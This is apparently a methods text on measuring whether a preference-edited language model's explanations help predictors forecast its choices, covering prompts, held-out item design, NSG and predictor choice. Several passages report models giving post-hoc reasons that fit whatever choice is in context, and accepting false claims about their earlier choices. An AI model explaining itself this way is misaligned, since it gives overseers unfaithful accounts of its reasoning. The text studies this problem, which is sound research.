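The simplest way to get a post-hoc explanation is to ask for it straight after the choice, but the model can then read its own answer and produce reasons that fit it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed how closely later answers follow what is already in the conversation. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no particular choice could yet exist, and the options the models later named were spread across all ten. When he let a model name an option and left it in the conversation, its later preference matched that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations fitted it too. In a control where he supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models repeated that reason,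 so they could report a reason when one was present.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to pick the better of two chatbot responses, then told them they had chosen the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B because it steered towards a solution. When told it had preferred A, it agreed and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

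The models had mostly given reasons with their first answer, which made the false choice easy to spot. When the first answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false choice. But preference-edited models give one-letter answers in these experiments, and Wu also found that models accept the false choice more often when their original preference was weak.

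*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer it can see, but does so much less when researchers attribute the answer to another model. To reduce this tendency, an experimenter could present the edited model's choice as someone else's and ask for the likely reasons, though the model would then no longer be explaining itself.

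If the model has made only one choice, inferring its reasons from that choice gives it only a limited advantage in a prediction test. The predictor sees the choice too, so an explanation that merely restates what the choice suggests adds little. This kind of inference is a much greater risk when the conversation contains many choices. After fifty pairs of flats, a capable model could estimate how much weight it gives each feature, much as the regression does. Its explanation might then predict new choices very well, even though another model could have written it from the same list of choices.

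*Alignment Revisited* warns that explanations can also influence choices, because a model that has just stated a principle may choose so as to stay consistent with it. This effect isn't dependable, though. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then put each model's own ranking into its instructions before it chose in moral dilemmas. This often failed to bring the choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. The model should still make its held-out choices in separate conversations, so that the explanation cannot affect the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

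### The numeric self-report prompt

Plunkett and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking for weights in a fresh conversation that contained no choice. Their prompt shows the edited model a character and two options, exactly as in a choice, but asks how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to 100. The model must reply only with JSON that pairs each attribute's name with a number, and must not report its decision. The options are meant to put the model in the position of making a choice, and leaving out the decision prevents the model from inferring its weights from it. They repeated this with 10 pairs of options per character, each in a separate conversation, and averaged the replies.

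Atkinson and colleagues used nearly the same prompt and averaged 24 replies per character. They also started each reply for the model with an opening brace and a quotation mark, so that it would continue in JSON.

It is odd to ask for the weights used "while making your decision" when the model has made no decision in that conversation. Shkolnikov's experiment suggests that the reply can't be a memory of a particular choice. At best it describes how the model would choose, which is what someone predicting its choices needs to know. An experimenter who wants free text could keep everything else the same and ask for two or three sentences on which attributes matter, in which direction and how strongly.

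Both groups dropped invalid replies, such as those that left out an attribute or invented one. Atkinson and colleagues also excluded replies that were not valid JSON, and for one experiment they kept only models with at least 90% valid replies. Some such rule is necessary because a missing weight can't be averaged. But the excluded replies may not be a random sample. A model might leave out area because area barely affects its choices, or add an attribute because that attribute does affect them. The forced opening also makes it hard for the model to reply "I don't know".

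Averaging can also hide disagreement between replies. If noise has a weight of 80 in half the replies and −80 in the other half, the average is 0, the same as if noise had been rated irrelevant in every reply.

Mahajan and colleagues show how much exclusions can change a result. They let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values, then left those answers out of the rankings. Such answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's total. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated values and forced choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, but the higher figure covers only the comparisons in which the model chose one value over the other. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. *Alignment Revisited* had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of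 its replies to the general questions were neutral, although it did choose in concrete scenarios.

If the edited model gives no usable explanation for an item, the experimenter can keep the item in the prediction test and use the predictor's earlier guess, since the predictor has nothing new to read. Suppose the model gives usable explanations for 60 of 100 items, and they raise the predictor's accuracy on those items by 10 percentage points. The gain over all 100 items is then 6 points.

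## Choosing the held-out items

The same explanation can score well or badly depending on which items the experimenter holds out. Suppose every held-out item is a choice between a bright, large flat and a dim, small one on an equally noisy street. The model would choose the bright, large flat both before and after the edit, and so would most people. The predictor gets every item right without reading the explanation, so even a perfect explanation can't raise its accuracy.

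Results for ordinary models vary a lot between sets of items. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations produced 42.8% of the largest possible improvement in prediction accuracy on questions about diabetes patients, but only 6.0% on dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, explanations from several models, including Gemma 3 12B, made predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* found that the original models' explanations did not help predictors, and suggests that this result may be less favourable than Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different.

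Those datasets differ in subject and difficulty as well as in how the researchers built the items. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* separates these factors better. It takes 50 original questions and writes seven follow-up questions for each, one per method, which tests each explanation on seven kinds of item.

### Writing items or drawing them from records

A language model can write the items. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ten new questions per explanation in a factual quiz, and for six in a task where the model being tested picks the better of two replies to a post. They included the explanation in the request so that the questions would be relevant to it. On average across three measures, GPT-3.5's quiz questions were 68% more varied than those from a program that rewords the original question without using the explanation.

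A model that writes new questions without constraints may write some that test the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues give an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The new question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor can't answer it without knowing what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong guess is no evidence against the explanation. The same problem would arise if an item described a flat as "above a jazz bar" instead of giving it a quiet rating of 2. A predictor who knows that the model likes noise would still have to guess how noisy the model thinks the flat is.

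Changing one feature of an existing input keeps the new item close to the explained one, but it can produce implausible or impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to their data, it produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month and a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. In one dilemma, a car that crashed into a barrier killed the pedestrians and spared its passengers. A model's answer to such a case reveals little about its ordinary choices.

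One-feature changes also miss interactions. An edited model might prefer noise in small flats but ignore it in large ones. If the experimenter starts from two large flats and changes only the noise, the choice stays the same, and an explanation that the model is indifferent to noise passes the test. The experimenter has to change area and noise together to expose the error.

Mayne and colleagues therefore drew their items from existing datasets. They sorted numerical features into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, and paired each record with others that differed from it in at most two features, so two patients in a heart-disease pair share at least 11 of 13 features. These pairs allow two features to change together and should rarely contain impossible combinations. However, two of the seven datasets don't contain real records. The employee data are synthetic, and the researchers generated the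 dilemmas with a program. Pairs that differ in at most two features also can't reveal an interaction among three.

For the flats, real listings would suit a developer who wants to know how well explanations predict choices in ordinary use. But large flats may mostly be on quiet streets, in which case preferring space and preferring quiet lead to the same choices. Sampling light, quiet and area independently avoids this problem, and almost every combination of the three is possible.

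### Filtering the items

Researchers usually discard some items, whatever their source. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the explanation implied an answer to it. For example, they would keep a question about whether pigs can use chopsticks if the model had explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, but not if it had explained that omnivores can eat meat. They kept about 59% of the quiz questions and 79% of the questions about replies.

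People don't always agree on what an explanation implies. One model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human, and its explanation gave the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it would compare lifespans again. Others objected that the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

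The filter avoids penalizing an explanation for questions it doesn't address, but it also means that each explanation is tested on its own set of items. "Light, noise and space all matter, and I weighed them carefully" doesn't imply a choice between any two flats, so the filter would discard every pair and leave nothing to score. Chen and colleagues partly compensate by also measuring how varied the remaining questions are. With an edited model, it is simpler to fix the items in advance and use the same ones for every explanation, so that a vague explanation produces no gain.

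Mayne and colleagues filtered their data so that each group of similar records would contain a mix of correct labels, such as patients with and without heart disease. But the predictor has to guess the model's answer, which is often not the correct one. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the same answer for almost every record in a dataset, so balanced labels did not produce balanced answers. Flats have no correct label anyway, so the experimenter can instead balance the choices that the edited model should make. The predictor then gains nothing by always guessing the brighter flat.

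*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* looks for new questions on which the tested model and the predictor disagree about the right answer, so that the predictor can't succeed simply by predicting its own answer. A language model wrote the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers made up to ten attempts to find a disagreement for each original question. Disagreements were much harder to find for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where predictors were also more accurate to begin with.

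Filtering for disagreement has other drawbacks. If the tested model gives a wrong answer by chance, the filter is likely to keep the question, although no explanation could have helped anyone predict that error. The selection also depends on the predictor, so a different predictor would need different items. The instructions to the question writer also require "objective, unambiguous answers", which rules out most questions of taste.

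The same study shows that an explanation can't cover changes the model had no reason to expect. In one experiment, the researchers added a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to the held-out question only. The model had to guess in advance which hint to discuss, and discussing the wrong one didn't help the predictor. Likewise, if a model explains its choice between two ordinary flats, it would be unfair to test that explanation on a flat with a swimming pool.

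### Diagnostic items

Editing a model's preferences makes surprising items easier to find. The experimenter can select diagnostic items, on which the unedited and target preferences imply opposite choices, without consulting the predictor or looking at the edited model's answers.

For the flats, the unedited weights were 20 for light, 30 for quiet and 80 for area, and the target weights were 70, −40 and 10. Suppose flat A gets five more hours of daylight than flat B, is three points quieter and has 40 square metres less. On the common scale, the differences (A minus B) are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up gives

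$$20(0.5)+30(0.3)+80(-0.4) = -13$$

with the unedited weights and

$$70(0.5)-40(0.3)+10(-0.4) = 19$$

with the target weights. A positive total means that the model should choose A and a negative one that it should choose B, so the edit should reverse this choice. The table adds three more pairs, and the totals for the half-edited model with weights of 45, −5 and 45.

| Flat A compared with flat B | Differences (light, quiet, area) | Unedited | Half-edited | Target | Diagnostic |
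|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours more light, 3 points quieter, 40 m² smaller | 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 | −13 | 3 | 19 | Yes |
| 5 hours more light, 2 points noisier, 60 m² larger | 0.5, −0.2, 0.6 | 52 | 50.5 | 49 | No |
| 2 hours more light, 6 points quieter, same area | 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 22 | 6 | −10 | Yes |
| 2 hours more light, 4 points quieter, same area | 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 16 | 7 | −2 | Yes, barely |

The experimenter needs diagnostic items on which each attribute in turn decides the choice, because a single item doesn't test every part of an explanation. Suppose the fully edited model's explanation falsely ranks light first and quiet second, and gives size almost no weight. On the pair with the 40-metre difference, a reader of this explanation still correctly predicts flat A, because A is both brighter and quieter. The mistake about quiet shows only when light and quiet favour one flat and the edited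 model chooses the other, as in the pair with a six-point difference in quiet.

The half-edited model chooses flat A in both of the pairs just mentioned, which matches the target in the first pair and the unedited model in the second. After a partial edit, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with weights estimated from the edited model's choices and mark the items where these weights and the unedited model's weights give different choices, because the edit changed the choice only on those items.

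With these weights, a little under half of randomly drawn pairs are diagnostic. The share is smaller for utility control, where about 680 of the 2,550 test questions are diagnostic. That is still plenty, although the unedited model may have had no clear preference on some of them.

The experimenter should mix ordinary items with the diagnostic ones, not tell the predictor which are which, and report accuracy on the two kinds separately. If every item were diagnostic, the predictor could do well by always guessing against common sense, and an explanation as empty as "my tastes are unusual" would be enough to prompt that. Suppose 30 of 100 items are diagnostic. Without explanations, the predictor gets 6 of those 30 right and 63 of the other 70. With explanations, it gets 21 and 59 right. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 80%, but this gain of 11 points combines a gain of 50 points on the diagnostic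 items with a loss of almost 6 on the ordinary ones. The explanations conveyed what the edit had changed but made the predictor slightly worse at guessing what had stayed the same.

### Near-ties and the order of the options

The last pair in the table is diagnostic in principle, but the target weights favour flat B by only 2 points. If the model's weight for quiet were −34 instead of −40, it would choose A. Estimates from a few dozen choices can easily be off by that much, so the experimenter can't be sure which choice an accurate explanation would imply for this pair. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum margin, say 10 points, under both sets of weights.

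The model's own answers may also vary on close calls. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always chose the more likely answer. It would achieve 91.0% of the possible improvement for Gemma 3 27B but only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, because the models sometimes gave the other answer. Actual explanations achieved about 35% for both, so most of their shortfall had causes other than this variation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* takes the majority of three answers on datasets where its models were often uncertain, which reduces this noise.

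A model may even report that it had no preference. When both options led to five deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked one case "arbitrarily". Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether this explanation was faithful, because that would require repeated answers to the same question. An experimenter could put close pairs into a separate set, ask the edited model about each pair many times, and have the predictor estimate how often the model picks each flat.

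Removing every close pair from the main set would make the test too easy. When the model strongly prefers one flat, a reader can predict its choice by knowing only roughly what it likes. Moderately close pairs show whether an explanation gets the relative strengths of the model's preferences right.

Flat A is always the brighter one in the table, so a model that tends to answer "A" would appear to prefer daylight, and an explanation that mentioned daylight would seem to predict choices that were actually caused by the order of the options. The experimenter should also present the held-out pairs in both orders, and set aside and count those on which the edited model chooses a different flat when the order changes. A predictor may also favor one position, so it should see the flats in random order.

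### Distance from the training items

The experimenter should set a minimum distance between each held-out pair and both the training pairs and the pair the model explained. A held-out pair that differs from one of these by only one square metre is not meaningfully new.

Explanations become less useful for predicting choices as the new items differ more from the one explained. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from Qwen3-32B on records that differed from the explained one in up to five features. The explanations achieved a steadily smaller share of the possible improvement in prediction as the number of differences grew, as one would expect when each explanation covers a single choice.

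The natural starting point for an edited model is new pairs of flats in the training format, with the same attributes but different values. The next items change the wording, for example by replacing the list of numbers with a letting agent's paragraph. The paragraph should still give the hours of daylight and the noise level, because an explanation that cites those attributes can't predict a choice between flats whose descriptions omit them. The items furthest from training come from a new domain, such as hotel rooms or offices.

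At each step, the experimenter must first check whether the preference carried over to the edited model's choices. If the model prefers noisy flats but quiet hotel rooms, the hotel choices count against its explanation only if it claimed to like noise wherever it stays. The experimenter should also keep the results for the three distances separate, since success at one may not extend to another. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, training that made models' reasoning more informative about hints carried over to new hints and new datasets, but not to the questions a language model had written.

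### Two options or free text

All the items so far offer two options, which makes them easy to score. The predictor and the model each name a flat, and their answers either match or don't. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* cuts its multiple-choice questions down to two options for a related reason. With more options, a hint in favour of one answer might move the model between two others, and it would be unclear whether the model had followed the hint. But guesses are right more often when there are fewer options, so the experimenter needs more items to detect a given gain.

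Free text is much harder to score because nobody can predict a model's exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for news summaries and medical advice from ordinary models. They had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into pieces of information, such as "include the key event". A new article was usable if it contained everything the explanation mentioned, and the score was the share of those pieces that also appeared in the model's new summary. For medical advice, they matched the patient's details against the new question and the suggested treatments against the new answer.

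This worked reasonably well for news. Human annotators found 74 of 76 new articles usable, and between 81% and 89% of the expected pieces appeared in the summaries, depending on whether the model gave its explanation before or after the summary. For medical advice, only 52 of 90 new questions were usable, and between 51% and 59% of the expected suggestions appeared. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

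Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the models' failure to follow their own explanations, because answers that the model wrote with the explanation in front of it scored 100%. That check shows that the method can recognise agreement. But a new question may contain every detail of the old one plus something that rightly changes the advice. In their own example, a patient with chest pain during exercise adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, and the model now advises him to stop taking it. A method that predicts the old advice counts this as a failure. The news scores are also hard to interpret, because anyone would expect a summary to include the key event and the study has no predictions made without explanations for comparison.

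Chen and colleagues suggest turning free text back into a choice. The predictor sees the model's real output among several fakes and picks the one that fits the explanation. If the edited model writes to a landlord, for instance, the fakes could be equally fluent letters that praise the quiet street or the large living room. The fakes have to conflict with the explanation, or the predictor can't tell them from the real letter even when the explanation is accurate. It is even easier to ignore the prose and ask the predictor which landlord the model wrote to.

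## Running the predictor and computing the score

The experimenter now has the edited model's explanations and a set of held-out items, so the predictor can start guessing.

### The two guesses

For each held-out item, the predictor sees an earlier item, the model's choice on it and the new item, and guesses the new choice, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth write the two guesses as

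$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}),$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $x$ the original item, $y$ the model's answer to it, $e$ the explanation and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the new item. Only $e$ is new in the second guess, so if the second guesses are more accurate on average, adding the explanation made them so.

The predictor needs to see the earlier choice both with and without the explanation, so that the explanation doesn't get credit for what the choice already reveals. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which predictors saw only the new item. With that baseline, the gain among the Qwen3 models was largest for the smallest one, Qwen3-0.6B, whose explanations had helped least in the main test. That model hardly varied its answers, so predictors could learn a lot from seeing a single one.

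A predictor can easily answer the question itself instead of predicting the model's answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) guards against this by including the line "your goal is to predict the AI's behaviour, not to answer the question yourself" in its prompt for a model predictor. The prompt also tells the predictor to pay attention to what the AI's reasoning relied on, apply the same process to the new question, think step by step and finish with a sentence in a fixed format. The warning matters even more with an edited model, because its choices will often look wrong to a sensible reader. The prompt for the first guess should include the same warning, or part of the gain could come from the warning instead of the explanation.

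A model predictor can make its two guesses in separate conversations, so the first can't influence the second. Human predictors will remember their first guess and may stick to it, so with enough participants, it is better to show each explanation to only a random half of them.

### Simulation precision and generality

Chen and colleagues scored only guesses made with an explanation. They asked people what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question. People were to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own general knowledge for anything it left out. *Simulation precision* is the share of these implied answers that the model then gave:

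$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right].$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the implied answer to question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, the explanation's precision is 6/8, or 75%.

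To check that this measure could detect bad explanations, they also took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The same check would be easy to run on an edited model by asking it to justify the flat it rejected.

Their second measure, *simulation generality*, is one minus the average similarity between two questions in $C^*$:

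$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'').$$

The function $\alpha$ measures how alike two questions are. Chen and colleagues tried three versions, two that count shared words or phrases and one that compares numerical representations of the sentences. In one of their examples, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" covers questions about Christians, Americans and children, so it is more general than an explanation that concerns only Muslims.

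Precision has no baseline. If everyone expects the model to choose the bright, large flat and it does, even an irrelevant explanation gets a perfect score if readers take it to imply that choice. Generality depends on how varied the covered questions are, not on whether the predictions are correct. Across the explanations tested, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (between −.007 and .048).

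Generality also doesn't suit the flats, because two pairs described with the same list of attributes share nearly all their words, even when one sets light against noise and the other sets noise against area. If the experimenter uses the same items for every explanation, it is simpler to report the share of items for which each explanation implies a choice.

### Simulatability gain and NSG

Mayne and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the explanation. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without it and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, then

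$$\text{simulatability gain} = a_1 - a_0, \qquad \text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

The second formula, the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), divides the gain by the largest gain possible. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% and a rise from 90% to 95% both have an NSG of .5, since each halves the errors. An NSG of 1 means that every guess was right with the explanation, and an NSG of 0 means that the explanation had no net benefit.

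Negative NSG values are harder to interpret. A 10-point fall in accuracy gives an NSG of −1 if accuracy started at 90%, but only −.2 if it started at 50%. The NSG also becomes unstable when the first guesses are nearly all correct, because the denominator is close to zero. It makes sense to report the two accuracies alongside the NSG.

Both formulas give net figures, so they don't show how many correct guesses the explanations made wrong. Hong and Roth therefore also counted the guesses that improved, stayed the same or got worse. In one case, the predictor had to guess how a model would answer a question about who was thought to have killed the Mongol emperor Tugh Temür. It first guessed correctly that the model would name El Temür. After reading the model's reasoning about another question, it predicted instead that the model would decline to answer.

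Accuracy also leaves out how sure the predictor was. If an explanation raises the predictor's probability for the dim flat from 10% to 45%, its guess is still the sunny one, so accuracy doesn't change. *Would this change your answer?* asks its predictors for the probability that a given change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and scores them by AUROC as well as accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so .5 is no better than guessing. An experimenter could ask for the probability that the edited model picks flat A and score it the same way. This would detect smaller improvements, but AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they are all too high.

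### An example with 200 items

Suppose the experimenter holds out 200 pairs of flats, of which 100 are diagnostic. The predictor guesses 120 correctly without the explanations and 156 with them, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. The gain is 18 percentage points, and the NSG is .18/.40, or .45.

| Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 diagnostic | 30 | 66 | 36 points | .51 |
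| 100 others | 90 | 90 | 0 points | 0 |
| All 200 | 120 | 156 | 18 points | .45 |

All of the improvement is on the diagnostic items. The predictor at first got only 30 of these right because it relied on common sense. The overall figures therefore depend on how many diagnostic items the experimenter included. With 50 diagnostic items and 150 others, and the same accuracy on each kind, the overall gain would be 9 points and the NSG would be .36. The figures for the diagnostic items alone would not change.

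The other 100 items show that the predictor wasn't just guessing against common sense. If it had reversed all its first guesses, it would have got 70 diagnostic items right, compared with 66 when it read the explanations, but only 10 of the other 100.

The experimenter also has to ask how much of the 36-point gain could be luck. The predictor guessed the same 100 items twice, so the relevant numbers are how many guesses changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Suppose the explanations fixed 42 guesses and broke 6. With $f$ fixed, $b$ broken and $n$ items in total, the standard error of the gain is

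$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(f+b)-\frac{(f-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{48-\frac{36^2}{100}} \approx .059.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 36 plus or minus 12 points (24 to 48). If the explanations had corrected 60 wrong guesses and made 24 correct ones wrong, the gain would still be 36 points, but the interval would widen to plus or minus 17. Four times as many items would halve the width of either interval.

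The gain can also be zero when the explanations change some guesses. On the other 100 items, they might have corrected five guesses and made five others wrong, which gives an interval of plus or minus 6 points around the gain. Because only 10 points of improvement were possible on these items, that narrow interval becomes a wide one for the NSG, from about −.6 to .6. This is another reason to rely on the NSG mainly where the predictor has plenty of room to improve.

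The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the experimenter uses each explanation for ten items, one misleading explanation can spoil all ten guesses, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A *bootstrap* can account for this. The experimenter repeatedly draws explanations at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time from all the items that belong to the drawn explanations. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. This method also works for the NSG, whose numerator and denominator are both uncertain.

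### People and models as predictors

Developers usually want explanations that help people, but few can pay people to make thousands of guesses. Whether a language model can replace them depends partly on how well people agree with each other. Chen and colleagues measured this with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Its formula has the same form as the NSG:

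$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If two people would agree on half the items by chance and in fact agree on three quarters, kappa is .25/.50, or .5.

All the annotators had passed an exam with at least nine of eleven questions right, and they could ask the researchers questions as they worked. Even so, their agreement was moderate on the factual quiz and low on the choice between two replies.

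| Agreement (kappa) | Factual quiz | Choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | .50 | .27 |
| Between people and GPT-4 | .49 | .30 |
| Between people and GPT-3.5 | .34 | .06 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human predictors, and they used it for the preference task but kept people for the quiz. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though on the preference task both levels of agreement were fairly low. Flats with three numerical attributes should leave less room for interpretation than replies to posts, at least when the explanation is specific.

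*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested human and model predictors on yes-or-no questions, with and without explanations. The 28 human predictors were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently, and they read only GPT-4's explanations. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, only 14 or 15 more correct guesses in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking the volunteers only whether the explanations helped would have given a much better impression than their accuracy justifies.

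The explanations seemed to help the model predictors far more than the volunteers. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the volunteers had to guess every time, while the models could reply that they couldn't tell, which the researchers counted as wrong. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by leading it to guess.

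One condition shows the size of this effect. GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning, GPT-3.5 guessed on 44% of the questions and was right on 36% of all questions. With it, GPT-3.5 guessed on 77% and was right on 66%. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 77%, a gain of 14 points instead of 30. To avoid this problem, an experimenter can make every predictor guess and ask for its confidence separately, as the study did with the volunteers.

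Individual guesses by people and models also differed a lot. GPT-3.5 gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers on 60% of the items without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 averaged about 57% in both conditions. Two predictors who each answered yes half the time would agree on 50% of items by chance.

The volunteers' written comments suggest why some explanations didn't help. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. A persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess.

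*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that explanations can leave a model predictor's answers unchanged because the predictor relies on what it already expects for the task. Even an accurate explanation from an edited model would then look useless. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, model predictors also tended to repeat the original answer when predicting the answer to the follow-up question. GPT-4.1 did this less often on all seven kinds of question, by 3 to 10 points, when given explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

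Mayne and colleagues found the opposite error. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, their predictors wrongly expected its answer to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from explanations making predictors less likely to overreact to small differences between items. This helps a reader, but an explanation may be able to do it without revealing much about how the model decides.

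For a first test of an edited model, it is practical to use other models as predictors. The edited model must not be the predictor, because it could just make the choice again. If the developer wants to claim that the explanations help users, a smaller group of people should also predict the edited model's choices on some of the items.

### Using several predictors

A single predictor can have its own peculiarities, so Mayne and colleagues used five. The table shows the predictors' accuracy and the NSG calculated from it.

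| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | .34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | .33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | .36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | .24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | .23 |

The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, against 11 or 12 for the others. Normalizing the gain reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. The comparison may not be exact, because the study lists about 20,000 pairs of predictions for each of the two strongest predictors and about 122,000 for each of the others. Still, an NSG seems to depend on both the explanation and the predictor, so scores from studies that use different predictors aren't directly comparable.

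The predictors agreed better on which models gave the more useful explanations. Mayne and colleagues compared how the five predictors ranked the 18 models and found a *Kendall's W* of .75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. When they averaged over four of the five predictors, the ranking hardly depended on which one they left out (.95). Even averages over two predictors gave similar rankings (.86). Hong and Roth repeated part of their reading-comprehension test with a second predictor, DeepSeek-R1. Step-by-step reasoning was again the most useful kind of explanation, although the gain fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points.

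The usual way to pool predictors is to average their accuracies and then calculate the NSG from the averages. Averaging the separate NSGs gives a different result. Suppose one predictor improves from 60% to 80% and another from 90% to 92%. Their NSGs are .50 and .20, which average .35, but their average accuracy rises from 75% to 86%, which gives an NSG of .44. Averaging accuracies first is less sensitive to predictors that had little room to improve. A majority vote would measure how well a panel can predict the model, but a user normally reads an explanation alone.

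Pooling doesn't correct a weakness that all the predictors share. Most language models probably have similar common-sense expectations, and an edit with random preferences goes against them. Predictors from a different family than the edited model are also worth including, because Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour explanations from other Gemma models, though Mayne and colleagues saw no such bias in the two OpenAI predictors. An experimenter should report each predictor's results as well as the average. If the explanations help four predictors and mislead the fifth, the average hides that failure from people who use the fifth model.

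### Results for ordinary models

In Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, average precision was about 80% on the factual quiz and 89% on choosing the better reply. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 points on the quiz and 6.5 points on choosing replies. Both models' explanations were far less precise than human-written ones.

These figures are hard to interpret because the study had no guesses made without explanations. Both tasks had two possible answers, so random guesses would be right half the time, and people who know the subject would do better even without an explanation. An unknown part of the 80% therefore has nothing to do with the explanations. Precision also doesn't simply follow difficulty. The models answered the quiz correctly more often than they picked the reply people preferred (76% against 67%), but their explanations were less precise on the quiz.

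Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time without explanations, depending on the model, and 70% to 82% with them. The NSG ranged from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, so explanations removed about a third of the errors for the better models. Rewording the role in Qwen3-32B's prompt, for example from a diagnosis assistant to a cardiologist, made no clear difference.

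Larger models did not always give better explanations. In the Qwen3 family, the NSG rose with model size, reaching 36% for the largest model. But GPT-5.2 scored 35%, only slightly more than the much smaller GPT-5 nano at 33%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28%. Longer reasoning brought little or no improvement.

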